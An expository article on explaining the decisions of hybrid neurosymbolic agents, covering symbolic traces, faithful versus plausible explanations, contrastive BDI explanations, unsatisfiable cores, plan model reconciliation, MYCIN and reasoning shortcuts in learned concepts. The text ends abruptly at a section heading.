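# Explaining the decisions of agents that combine symbolic reasoning with machine learning, and the effect on user trust

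## Hybrid agents and what it means to explain their decisions

A hybrid agent is a computer system that combines a learned component with a symbolic one to choose actions or reach verdicts. The learned component, such as an image classifier or a language model, gets its behaviour from training on data. The symbolic component applies explicit rules, plans or logic to named symbols. Researchers call the study of such systems "neurosymbolic AI", and attempts to join the two components go back at least to the late 1980s.

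Hybrid agents combine symbolic reasoning with machine learning because each can make up for weaknesses in the other. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) gives the usual account: symbolic reasoning is sound but brittle when information is incomplete, while neural networks learn well from messy data but often lack explicit reasoning that a person could follow. For example, it is close to impossible to write a rule that finds a traffic light in raw pixels, but the rule "stop if the light is red" takes only a few seconds to write.

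Many researchers also hope that the combination will make decisions easier to explain. Explaining a decision means answering a question from someone, such as a customer, an operator or an auditor, about why the system reached it. A neural network on its own provides only a very long calculation over numbers. A hybrid agent also leaves a symbolic trace, a record of the symbols, rules, goals or proof steps that produced the result. People can read the trace because the symbols have names. A concept is a named symbol, such as "red light", that the learned component outputs and the symbolic component reasons over.

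### Ways of joining the two components

Researchers have not settled on one list of hybrid designs. Henry Kautz's 2022 scheme has six categories, while *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, uses nine. The survey also defines the field fairly narrowly. Symbols must have well-defined semantics and take part directly in learning or inference, so a language model does not qualify just because it looks up documents or writes out its reasoning in prose.

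In the simplest design, a neural network passes its output to a set of rules. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) discusses a driving system that must stop at red lights or for pedestrians. The network turns the camera image into concepts, often with a probability for each, and the rules use only those concepts. Some neurosymbolic methods instead use rules only during training, to penalize outputs that break them. The trained network then runs without rules, so there is no symbolic reasoning to inspect when it makes a decision. Marra and colleagues give this as a reason to keep the symbolic component explicit.

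Belief-desire-intention agents start from goals. Such an agent keeps a store of beliefs about the world, a set of desires (states of the world that it might bring about) and a set of intentions, which are the desires it has committed to pursuing. Programmers usually write the plans in advance, and the agent selects among them according to its beliefs and intentions. Machine learning can be used in the agent's perception. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of 98 papers, describes a system by de Mello and colleagues in which a neural network processes what the agent senses. The network's output becomes a belief, which the agent uses to choose a plan. Only eight of the surveyed papers put machine learning into sensing, and only seven put it into the revision of beliefs.

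*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) gives an example of such an agent's trace in words. A robot mixes pancake ingredients by hand, and the explanation lists two goals (to make pancake mix and to make pancakes) and the belief "I do not have a mixer." If a camera network had supplied that belief because it missed a mixer at the back of the cupboard, the explanation would be worded exactly the same.

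A language model can also serve as a translator. The user describes a problem in ordinary language, the model rewrites it in a formal one, and a separate program does the reasoning. That program may be a solver, which decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, or a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In the 2023 system LLM+P, the model writes the problem in PDDL, the dominant language for planning tasks, and passes it to a planner. *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) adds a check that accepts the solver's output as an answer only if the problem statement supports the formal version. Such a check is useful because a solver can succeed on the specification it receives even if the user meant something else, as *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) points out.

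Real systems often mix these designs. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for simulated household tasks. A vision-language model first explores the rooms and records facts, such as that the apple is inside the fridge. A language model then writes a plan. At every step, a formal description of the available actions rules out any word fragment that could not continue an action whose preconditions hold, and a tree search chooses among the remaining continuations. With open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, the agent completed 94.5 to 99.5% of tasks in one simulated environment and 90.3 to 97.8% in another. Every plan it returns is executable according to the formal description. Whether the plan also works in the simulated house depends on whether that description is sound and whether the agent identified the right objects during exploration.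 The remaining failures occur mainly during exploration.

In regulated industries, the symbolic component may be a process model, a formal chart of which step follows which. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, give an example from drug manufacturing. When something goes wrong in production, the process model reaches a step called "classify severity". Software then gives the language model a description of the problem, the relevant procedures and past cases, and prompts it to choose one of three labels: minor, major or critical. Before the process moves on, the software checks that the answer has the right form and that a "critical" label triggers the mandatory notice to the regulator. This is a position paper, and they acknowledge that they have not yet shown the scheme is feasible in practice. *From Process Models to Composable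 Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes SemTalk, an existing tool with a simpler division of labour. The process model fixes the order of activities and the conditions for each branch, and the language-model agent works out how to carry out the activity assigned to it.

In the last design, a learned policy chooses actions and a rule layer, called a shield, can block them. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe this method in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, a program computes risk(s, a) for every state s and action a. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking a, even if every later action is as safe as possible. The designer picks a threshold δ, and the shield permits an action only if risk(s, a) ≤ δ. The paper's sample code sets δ to 0.05 and the horizon to 15 steps. A pre-shield hides forbidden actions before the policy chooses, while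 a post-shield lets the policy choose and then replaces a forbidden action with a safer one, such as braking. If every action in a state exceeds the threshold, the pre-shield allows the least risky ones. The shield requires a model of the environment, and its guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

### An invented loan refusal

A bank might use the simplest kind of hybrid agent to decide on loan applications. An applicant uploads three payslips and a bank statement. A neural document reader processes the scans and outputs one of two concepts, "income verified" or "income not verified". The bank's credit department has written a rule that refuses any loan when the concept is "income not verified". For this applicant, the reader outputs "income not verified", so the rule applies and the bank sends a letter saying it refused the loan because income was not verified.

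The letter describes the rule accurately, and the bank can demonstrate this by changing the symbol to "income verified" and running the rule again with everything else unchanged. The refusal then disappears, assuming no other rule prevents approval. But the applicant has a job and sent the payslips, and probably wants to know why they were not good enough. The scan may have been blurred, the employer may use a layout that was rare in the document reader's training data, or the figures on the payslips may disagree with the bank statement. The symbolic trace is identical in all three cases, though the sensible next step for the applicant is different in each.

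The wording can also mislead. In the trace, "Income was not verified" records only that a network produced a certain output, but it reads like a finding about the applicant's papers. The output may not mean what the credit department meant by it, because a system can give correct answers and obey its rules while its concepts have the wrong meaning, a problem known as a reasoning shortcut.

Marra and colleagues note that an explanation of this type accurately reports the symbolic reasoning, but leaves open how the network arrived at the symbols it passed on. Each design leaves a different part unexplained. A process model explains why someone or something had to classify severity at this moment, but not why the label was "major". A shield explains why an action was blocked, but not why the policy preferred that action in the first place.

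### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank finds its letter too curt and uses a language model to write a friendlier one. The new letter says, with regret, that the amounts on the payslips did not match the deposits in the account. This tells the applicant what to check, but it misstates the reason for the decision if the document reader never compared those amounts.

A faithful explanation correctly describes the computation that produced the decision. A plausible explanation is one people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. This form of the distinction owes much to Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Their example is a separate text generator that learns from explanations written by humans. It becomes good at producing explanations that people accept, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model did. They argue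 that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

For neural networks, faithfulness is hard even to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe the model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Symbolic structure has an advantage here. Rombach and colleagues call a symbolic process trace "faithful by construction" because it records the steps that the process engine took, and they contrast it with a language model's rationale, which is reconstructed after the fact. An explanation of a whole hybrid decision will therefore be guaranteed faithful in some parts and only a best guess in others.

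Faithfulness is also different from correctness. Mättas and colleagues warn that a well-formed query, rule or trace can still support a wrong conclusion. If the applicant's income is in order but the scan was blurred, the bank's original curt letter faithfully explains a mistaken refusal.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Explanations are also meant to help the people who work with these systems. A loan officer, for example, might review the agent's verdicts before they go out. Her trust is her attitude towards the agent, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Her reliance is what she does with its advice, that is, whether she confirms or overturns each verdict. Trust and reliance can differ, as when she rates the agent poorly on the questionnaire but still confirms every verdict because the queue is long.

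Calibrated trust rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right. In behaviour, it means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance. It is not enough to accept advice as often as the system is right. Suppose the agent gives 100 yes-or-no verdicts and 80 are right. An officer who confirms them all makes 80 correct decisions. An officer who confirms 80 picked at random can expect only 68 correct decisions, by confirming 64 correct verdicts and overturning 4 wrong ones. To do better than confirming everything, an officer has to be able to tell which individual verdicts are wrong.

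### Two claims about hybrid agents

Much of the interest in explaining hybrid agents rests on two claims: that symbolic structure makes decisions explainable, and that explanations calibrate trust.

Many surveys and position papers from 2026 support the claim about explainability. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, conclude that neurosymbolic approaches are the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly for applications that need explainability and trustworthiness. Scaraggi and colleagues see symbols as a shared vocabulary between people and machines. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, also look for gains in explainability, but they note that complicated domains are hard to fit into rules fixed in advance. These are mostly arguments about what the designs should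 make possible. Rombach and colleagues cite a review of 167 neurosymbolic publications, of which only 28% dealt with explainability.

Marra and colleagues write that neurosymbolic models are typically "interpretable by design" when the complexity of the symbolic reasoning is bounded and the meanings of the neural and symbolic components are aligned. The loan agent meets the first condition because it has only one rule to read. A solver may not meet it. Marra and colleagues praise solvers for handling problems with millions of variables, which no human could do, and a person who cannot do the reasoning will understand little of a complete record of it. The same power that makes a solver useful therefore makes its trace harder to read. The second condition requires "income not verified" to mean the same thing in the network's outputs as in the rule, and a reader cannot confirm this from the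 trace.

When both conditions hold, a user can correct a wrong symbol and improve the prediction, as Marra and colleagues point out. The loan officer can open the payslips, see that they are in order, change the concept and rerun the rule without learning why the reader made the mistake. The bank can then use her corrections as training data.

This literature offers less evidence that explanations calibrate trust. Marra and colleagues list "understanding when reliance is justified" among the uses of an explanation. Mättas and colleagues say developers should test trust calibration with users, along with error detection and error correction. Few appear to have done so. Stan's *Symbols and Neurons*, a review of 273 studies, found that hybrid designs reported traceable reasoning but that human-subject studies were scarce.

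Explainability does not guarantee calibrated trust either. The officer needs information that differs between bad and good refusals to overturn the bad ones and confirm the good ones, but the explanation "refused because income was not verified" is the same for both. A confidence score from the document reader might help her if it is lower for misread documents, but Agiollo and Omicini caution that neural networks can be overly confident.

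## What the symbolic part can explain

Decision trees are the simplest case in which an explanation can be read from a symbolic trace. A tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a prediction, and the tests along the way form a rule. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) gives the example of a tree that predicts whether a cup of water is liquid from the room temperature T₁ and the number of degrees T₂ that a heater adds. When the room is at −10 °C and the heater adds 20 degrees, the explanation is the rule "0 < T₁ + T₂ < 100, therefore liquid". A program can also reason with this rule. Given only the room temperature, it can work out that the water is liquid whenever the heater adds more than 10 and less than 110 degrees.

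Other symbolic components produce longer traces, much of which is irrelevant to what the user wants to know, so explaining a decision mostly means choosing what to leave out.

### Agents with goals and plans

Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* gives an algorithm for making that choice in belief-desire-intention agents. It works on a goal-plan tree, with the agent's main goal at the top and actions at the bottom. Some goals require the agent to do everything beneath them, in a set sequence or in any order. Others require it to choose one option, and each option can have a condition that must hold before the agent may choose it.

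Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get decent free coffee from Ann's office if she is there. Or it can buy good, expensive coffee at a shop if it has money. Suppose Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there.

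A user now asks, "Why did you get your own card?" The algorithm starts at that action, works its way up the tree and collects three kinds of explanatory factor:

- **Desires** are the goals above the action. The algorithm skips goals that only offer a choice, because the option taken is more informative: "I wanted kitchen coffee" tells the user more than "I wanted coffee". This gives one factor, the desire for kitchen coffee.
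- **Beliefs** include the conditions that made the action possible, both for the action itself and for the goals above it. They also include the preconditions of earlier actions, except those that the agent brought about itself. (Being at the shop is a precondition of buying coffee there, but walking to the shop takes care of it.) Finally, they include failed conditions that ruled out other options. This gives three factors: the agent had its own card, a staff card was available, and Ann was not in her office.
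- **Valuings** are preferences. If an option was open and the agent passed it over, the algorithm records that the agent valued the chosen option more. This gives two factors: the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The full explanation therefore has six factors, most of which are irrelevant if the user wanted to know why the agent didn't borrow a card. The user can ask this explicitly with a contrastive question, such as "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" The algorithm then uses the alternative that the user names, called the foil, to filter the factors.

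The filter finds where the paths to the action and the foil separate in the tree. It removes desires and conditions that lie above both actions, since they would have applied in either case, and choices the agent made higher up the tree. It also removes preconditions of earlier actions, on the argument that someone who asks about this action found nothing odd in the ones before it. In the coffee example, the paths separate at the goal of getting a staff card. The filter therefore removes the desire for kitchen coffee, the availability of a staff card, Ann's absence and the preference over shop coffee. The remaining factors are that the agent had its own card and preferred using it to using a colleague's.

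People often leave the foil unstated. The algorithm then considers every action that could have come first on another branch and keeps any factor that helps explain the contrast with at least one of them. For the coffee agent, the possible foils are getting a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. Explaining the contrast with the shop requires all six factors, so the answer is no shorter than before. Shortening it depends on knowing which alternative the user has in mind.

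A wrong guess can also remove the factor that the user needed. In one of Winikoff's examples, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation includes the fact that the first side is ready. The contrastive one is just "I did this because I have a spatula", which answers a user who expected the robot to toss the pancake but doesn't help one who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment.

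To measure how much the filter shortens explanations, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees, each with at least 20 nodes, at most five levels and two to five branches per goal. He based these settings on a published goal-plan tree with 22 nodes. For every action, a program simulated a history that included the action, then computed the full explanation and a contrastive explanation for each valid foil. When the full explanation had more than ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly the same, however long the full one was. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application.

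This result makes sense because a full explanation grows with the number of earlier actions and higher-level choices, and the filter tends to remove both. But the test only counts factors in artificial trees, and it assumes the foil is known. In Winikoff's separate trial with people, participants did not always prefer the shorter answer.

### Proofs and conflicting rules

When the symbolic component is a logic solver, the explanation can be a proof. Suppose the bank from the earlier loan example has four rules:

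1. The bank approves a loan only if the applicant's income is verified.
2. Income counts as verified only if the document reader accepts the payslips.
3. The bank approves a loan only if the applicant is an adult.
4. The bank approves a loan only if the applicant's existing debts are below €20,000.

The applicant is 34 and has debts of €5,000, but the document reader rejected the payslips. By rule 2, the income is therefore not verified, so by rule 1 the bank cannot approve the loan. This two-step proof does not use rules 3 or 4.

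A solver can reach the same result by contradiction. It adds the statement "the bank approves this loan" to the rules and facts, and finds that they cannot all be true together. To explain why, the solver looks for a minimal unsatisfiable subset, which many researchers also call an unsatisfiable core. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) defines this as a set of constraints that cannot all hold, although every smaller selection from the set can. Here the core consists of the approval, rule 1, rule 2 and the rejected payslips, and removing any one of these four statements resolves the conflict.

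A simple way for a program to find a core is to remove statements one at a time, putting a statement back only if the conflict disappears without it. The statements left after the program has tried them all form a core.

Now suppose the applicant's debts are €30,000. The approval then also conflicts with rule 4 and the debts, so there are two cores. A program that starts by removing rule 1 will still find a conflict, so it discards rule 1 and ends up with the core about debts, while a program that starts by removing rule 4 ends up with the core about payslips. Each core is a valid reason for the refusal, and the order of removal determines which one the applicant hears about. If the bank mentions only the payslips, she may send better scans and get a second refusal. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, says that a core shows which constraints are *sufficient* for an inconsistency;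 other sets of constraints can also be sufficient.

An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a minimal correction set, which is a set of statements whose removal resolves every conflict, with nothing removed unnecessarily. If the approval has to stay, a correction set must resolve both conflicts, for example by changing the verdict on the payslips and the amount of debt. In general, a correction set contains at least one statement from every core.

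*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two ideas to explain why a planner cannot satisfy all of a user's goals. For example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a sports match. Cooking and the match both happen in the evening, so those two goals form the only core, and dropping either one is a minimal correction. If the parent has already decided on the match and asks how to find time to cook, the system answers that they would have to skip the match. The number of cores and corrections can grow exponentially with the number of goals, so the system also needs a way to choose which to present. In a pilot study, lay users often struggled to think of questions, and Fouilhé and colleagues added a component that suggests some.

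A reader may accept every rule in a long proof and still fail to follow the argument. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* divides the solution of a puzzle such as Sudoku into small steps. Each step combines some known facts and constraints to derive a new fact, which later steps can use. For example, if a row contains every digit except 7, the empty cell must be 7, because assuming otherwise leads to a contradiction. A minimal core of that contradiction contains only the facts and constraints that the step requires, though another step may be shorter or easier to follow.

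### Plans and the user's model of the task

A user can also understand every step of a plan and still find it strange because she is mistaken about what the agent can do. Explaining the plan in the planner's own terms won't help much if those terms differ from hers. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls that approach a soliloquy and proposes that an explanation should instead supply the relevant differences between the agent's model of the task and the user's.

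In this setting, a model lists the starting situation, the goal and the available actions, with the preconditions, effects and cost of each action. The robot chooses a plan π that is the cheapest in its own model. In the user's model, π may look wasteful or even impossible. An explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model, all of them true in the robot's model. Let M be the user's model after the corrections. The explanation is complete if

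C(π, M) = C*(M),

where C(π, M) is the cost of the robot's plan in that model and C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal. The user does not have to name a foil, since the plan is now at least as good as every alternative that she could think of.

In the paper's example, a robot called Fetch has to carry a block to another place. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down. Fetch can topple over if it moves with its arm out and its torso raised, so its model requires a tucked arm and a lowered torso before any move. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The user knows none of this and sees the tucking as a wasted step. Telling her just that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan optimal for her.

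That explanation leaves out the torso. If the user later learns that Fetch must also lower its torso before moving, but still doesn't know that tucking the arm does this, she will expect a separate crouching step and the original plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define monotonic explanations, which remain valid whatever else the user learns about the robot's model. The shortest one for Fetch has two parts: tucking the arm lowers the torso, and moving requires a lowered torso.

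Even then, the user's model lacks the rule that Fetch can move only with its arm tucked, so she could reasonably conclude that crouching alone is enough. The explanation justifies this plan, but she could not safely rely on it to write her own.

To find the shortest complete explanation, a program starts from the user's model and tries corrections, first one at a time and then in combination, until the robot's plan becomes optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems. When the two models differed in ten places, one or two corrections were enough in the Rover problems, and two or three were enough in a block-stacking domain. In the Logistics problems, the models differed in five places and the explanation needed four or all five corrections. The search also became slow as the number of differences grew. One block-stacking problem took 18 seconds with three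 differences and almost two hours with ten. No people took part in these tests. The program created each "human" model by deleting random preconditions and effects from the robot's model.

Real users are harder to model. The method assumes that the robot has the user's model in the same formal language as its own, and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) also questions whether an explanation needs an optimal plan. Hybrid systems mix discrete steps with continuous change, such as a vehicle with a fuel level, and optimal planning for them is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), several sets of corrections can also tie for the shortest explanation, and users value some more than others even when they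 are theoretically equivalent.

One way around the missing user model is to let users propose alternatives. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a user's contrastive question into an extra constraint on the planning problem. If Fetch's user asks why the robot tucked its arm instead of moving straight away, the planner can look for a plan without the tucking step. It will find none, and that result is informative even though the planner has no model of what she believed.

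In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) use the user's question to infer how the user's understanding differs from the robot's. Their robot is a wheelchair-mounted arm for people with severe motor impairments. If the user asks why the robot cannot grasp the "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to the robot's symbol for a green mug. The system then checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether the action is available, whether the robot currently sees the object and whether a precondition is missing. It bases its explanation on the check that accounts for the disagreement.

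The user can correct the robot's beliefs. If the robot will not open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open, she can say that it is closed, and the system will overwrite the belief. This is a sensible addition because the user's model may be the correct one.

Besch and colleagues ran 40 test conversations three times each. The system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of the failures caused by a missing precondition. Many of the errors came from odd names in the robot's database. For example, the database listed a kitchen cabinet under its IKEA product name, which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. Adding a dictionary of unusual names raised the 79% to 92%. These scores average the judgements of one of the researchers and the language model that produced the explanations. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study.

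Model reconciliation is faithful only because every correction must be true in the robot's model. Completeness by itself requires only that the user come to see the plan as optimal, which a false statement could also achieve. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without the truth requirement, a planner could give explanations that contradict its own model.

### Length

Even small agents can produce long explanations. In another of Winikoff's examples, a search-and-rescue drone flies towards a depot to collect supplies. The full explanation has seven parts, among them that the drone's battery is not low and that it has received no new requests. The contrastive version has two: the drone is not holding the supplies and is not at the depot. Size is also a problem for decision trees, which State and colleagues describe as inherently transparent unless they are large, but often too large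 to understand directly.

Leaving material out makes an explanation easier to read but less useful for checking the decision. If the drone's battery was nearly empty, someone who could see the battery gauge would spot the mistaken belief in the seven-part explanation but not in the two-part one. An auditor looking for errors may therefore want the full trace, even if an operator in the field has no time to read it.

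### Why the rule is right

A complete trace can still lack the reasons behind the rules. Researchers found this with MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s. MYCIN asked a doctor questions about a patient and applied rules to work out which organisms might be causing an infection and which drugs to prescribe. It had no learned component, so its explanations show what symbolic traces can do under favourable conditions. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, MYCIN developers Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected both experts and non-experts to be more likely to accept such a program if it could explain its actions.

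The doctor could type WHY in response to any question. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. The doctor types WHY, and the program replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. When the doctor types WHY again, it replies that this bears on whether the patient has received corticosteroids. After a third WHY, MYCIN prints rule 543, which suggests *E. coli* and two other kinds of bacteria as possible causes of bacterial meningitis when the patient is receiving corticosteroids and the only evidence is circumstantial.

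These answers are faithful. MYCIN answered every WHY with the rule that needed the information and the goal that the rule served. But a medical student would probably also want to know what steroids have to do with *E. coli*. Steroids weaken the immune response, which allows bacteria that normally live in the body to cause an infection. MYCIN could not explain this because nobody had put it into the program.

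Clancey came across the problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. His best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Clancey concluded that the justifications for MYCIN's rules "lie outside of the rule base". Doctors also need these justifications to make decisions, because a doctor who has only the rule cannot tell whether a life-threatening infection would make an exception reasonable.

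Some features of the trace also looked meaningful when they were not. MYCIN tried rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroids rule was number 543. Some conditions had a purpose that the rule did not state. One rule required the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The person who wrote it added the age condition on the assumption that children were not alcoholics, but a reader could easily mistake it for medical evidence about the infection.

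One remedy is to write the reasons down. Clancey built a program that did this for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to a general account of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. To explain why alcoholism counts as evidence for one kind of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient more susceptible to infection.

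This remedy has limits. Doctors often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct. A listener can also ask for the reason behind any reason, so the tetracycline explanation soon leads to the theory of chemical bonds. How far an explanation should go depends on what the listener already knows and wants to do, but Wallis and Shortliffe observe that MYCIN did not adapt its explanations to the questioner's objectives or characteristics.

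In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that in the 1970s he and his colleagues saw the explanation of a rule as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He later came to see it as an after-the-fact rationale that helps later readers understand why someone wrote the rule and improve it, but does not prove the rule correct.

The newer methods leave the same gap. A core can show that the bank's €20,000 debt limit prevented a loan, but not why the bank chose €20,000. The coffee agent can report that it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee, but it cannot explain why unless its designer records a reason, such as the price. Winikoff notes that designers can add such information to the goal-plan tree.

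### Inputs taken as given

Every method described here takes its input symbols as given. The explanation treats the rejected payslips as a fact, like the pancake robot's belief that it had no mixer, even if the document reader made a mistake or its output does not mean what its name suggests.

One response is to make the learned component symbolic too, by training a decision tree to imitate it. REASONX can work with such a surrogate tree and give the user a readable rule for a neural network's verdict. But the rule describes the tree, and State and colleagues stress that the user can learn about the network from it only if the tree and the network agree closely enough. To measure agreement, they use the estimated probability, for each of the tree's verdicts, that the network would give the same one. Even when the verdicts match, the network may not have used the same tests as the tree.

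MYCIN's inputs were easier to explain because they came from the doctor using it. If she asked how it had concluded that the patient had not received steroids, it cited rule 395 and question 23, the last question it had asked before drawing the conclusion. She had answered that question herself and could correct the answer if it was wrong. In the bank's hybrid agent, the explanation can be traced back only as far as the document reader's output.

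## Whether learned symbols mean what their names say

Whether the document reader's output means what its name suggests depends largely on how the bank trained the reader. The bank could pay people to mark thousands of old applications "income verified" or "income not verified". A network trained on these marks would still make mistakes, but it would be learning the right distinction. Because marking applications is expensive and the bank already has a record of which loans it approved, it might train the network on those decisions instead.

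Suppose the bank refuses a loan if the applicant's income is not verified or if the job is temporary, and the network has to detect both from the payslips. Training adjusts the network until applying the rules to its outputs gives the right decisions. A network that outputs "income not verified" for every temporary worker can get every decision right, because the bank refuses those applicants anyway. But a temporary worker with payslips that verify her income will get a letter saying the bank could not verify it.

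This is a reasoning shortcut. Researchers train most neurosymbolic predictors on final labels alone because labels for individual concepts can be expensive to collect, according to *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026).

### Why label accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut

Every input x, such as a photograph from a car's camera, has true concepts g, such as whether a red light is present. The network turns x into learned concepts c, and the rules turn c into a label β(c). If the rules are right, the correct label is β(g). Training compares β(c) with the correct label but never compares c with g.

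If the network treats all inputs with the same true concepts alike, its behaviour amounts to a mapping α from true concepts to learned ones. The intended mapping leaves everything as it is, so that α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is any other mapping that the network can learn for which

β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination of true concepts g in the training data. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, put the same idea in terms of the training objective: a shortcut fits the training labels as well as any version of the network could, although its concepts differ from the true ones. Further training on those labels can't correct it because there is no error left to correct.

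Label accuracy therefore doesn't help find a shortcut. If the equation holds for every possible combination of concepts, the faulty system and the correct one give identical labels on every image, so even an exhaustive test set won't distinguish them.

### Red lights and pedestrians

The standard example is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may otherwise go. The true concepts form a pair (red light, pedestrian), with 1 for present and 0 for absent. To get every label right, the network must map (0, 0) to itself, because it is the only pair that means "go". The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all mean "stop", so the network can map each of them to any of the three. This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible mappings, of which one is intended and 26 are shortcuts.

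In general, if M combinations of concepts lead to the same label, they multiply the number of mappings that get every label right by M to the power M. Suppose the car also needs a green light before it may go. The three concepts now have eight combinations, of which one means "go" and seven mean "stop". If all eight occur in the data, 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings get every label right. If the rules gave each combination its own label, only the intended mapping would remain.

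Probabilities do not remove the ambiguity. Many neurosymbolic systems compute the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, and treats the two as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same result. Training raises or lowers this total, but the label does not determine how much each concept should contribute to it.

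These counts measure how many shortcuts the rules allow, not how likely a network is to learn one. A network may still learn the intended concepts. Marconato and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often shortcuts occur in real applications, though researchers have found them in many benchmark tasks.

One of the 26 shortcuts outputs "red light" whenever either hazard is present and never outputs "pedestrian". When someone crosses the road at a green light, the car correctly stops, but the symbolic trace gives a red light as the reason. The trace is faithful, but it misleads an engineer about what happened on the road.

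While the rule stays the same, this shortcut does no harm to the car's decisions. The trouble starts when engineers reuse the learned concepts. Suppose they install the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians:

| On the road | Learned concept | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule | Correct decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | Go | Go | Go |
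| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | **Stop** |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | **Stop** |

The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though its rules are correct. Only four of the 27 mappings that work for the ordinary car give the right decision in every row under the emergency rule.

The same fault can undermine a formal proof of safety. An engineer might prove that the ambulance always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is present. For this network, the proof holds only because the network never outputs "pedestrian". Marconato and colleagues therefore count formal verification, explanation and reuse among the benefits that depend on concepts having the right meaning.

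### Reading each concept from its own input

The driving example has 27 solutions because one network receives the whole picture and produces both concepts. Suppose instead that a red-light detector receives only a cropped picture of the traffic light, and a pedestrian detector receives only the road. With no red light and no pedestrian, the car must go, so both detectors have to output 0. With a red light and no pedestrian, the pedestrian detector still outputs 0, so the red-light detector has to output 1 to make the car stop. By the same argument, the pedestrian detector has to output 1 when there is a pedestrian and no red light, which leaves only the intended mapping.

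This works only if the training data show each hazard without the other. If pedestrians appear in the photographs only when the light is red, a system whose pedestrian detector never responds will also get every label right.

The separate inputs also matter. Two networks that both receive the whole photograph can still produce all 27 mappings, because nothing stops the one named "red light" from responding to pedestrians. To crop each object out of a real street scene, somebody has to draw boxes around the objects or another network has to find them, and Marconato and colleagues warn that networks used for this can introduce errors.

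For some rules, processing each input separately does not guarantee that the learned symbols mean what their names say. For example, suppose a task has two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is whether the digits differ. If a network sees both images at once, 16 mappings from image pairs to digit pairs get every label right. If the same network reads each image separately, two mappings still do, the intended one and one that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

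### Digits that add up

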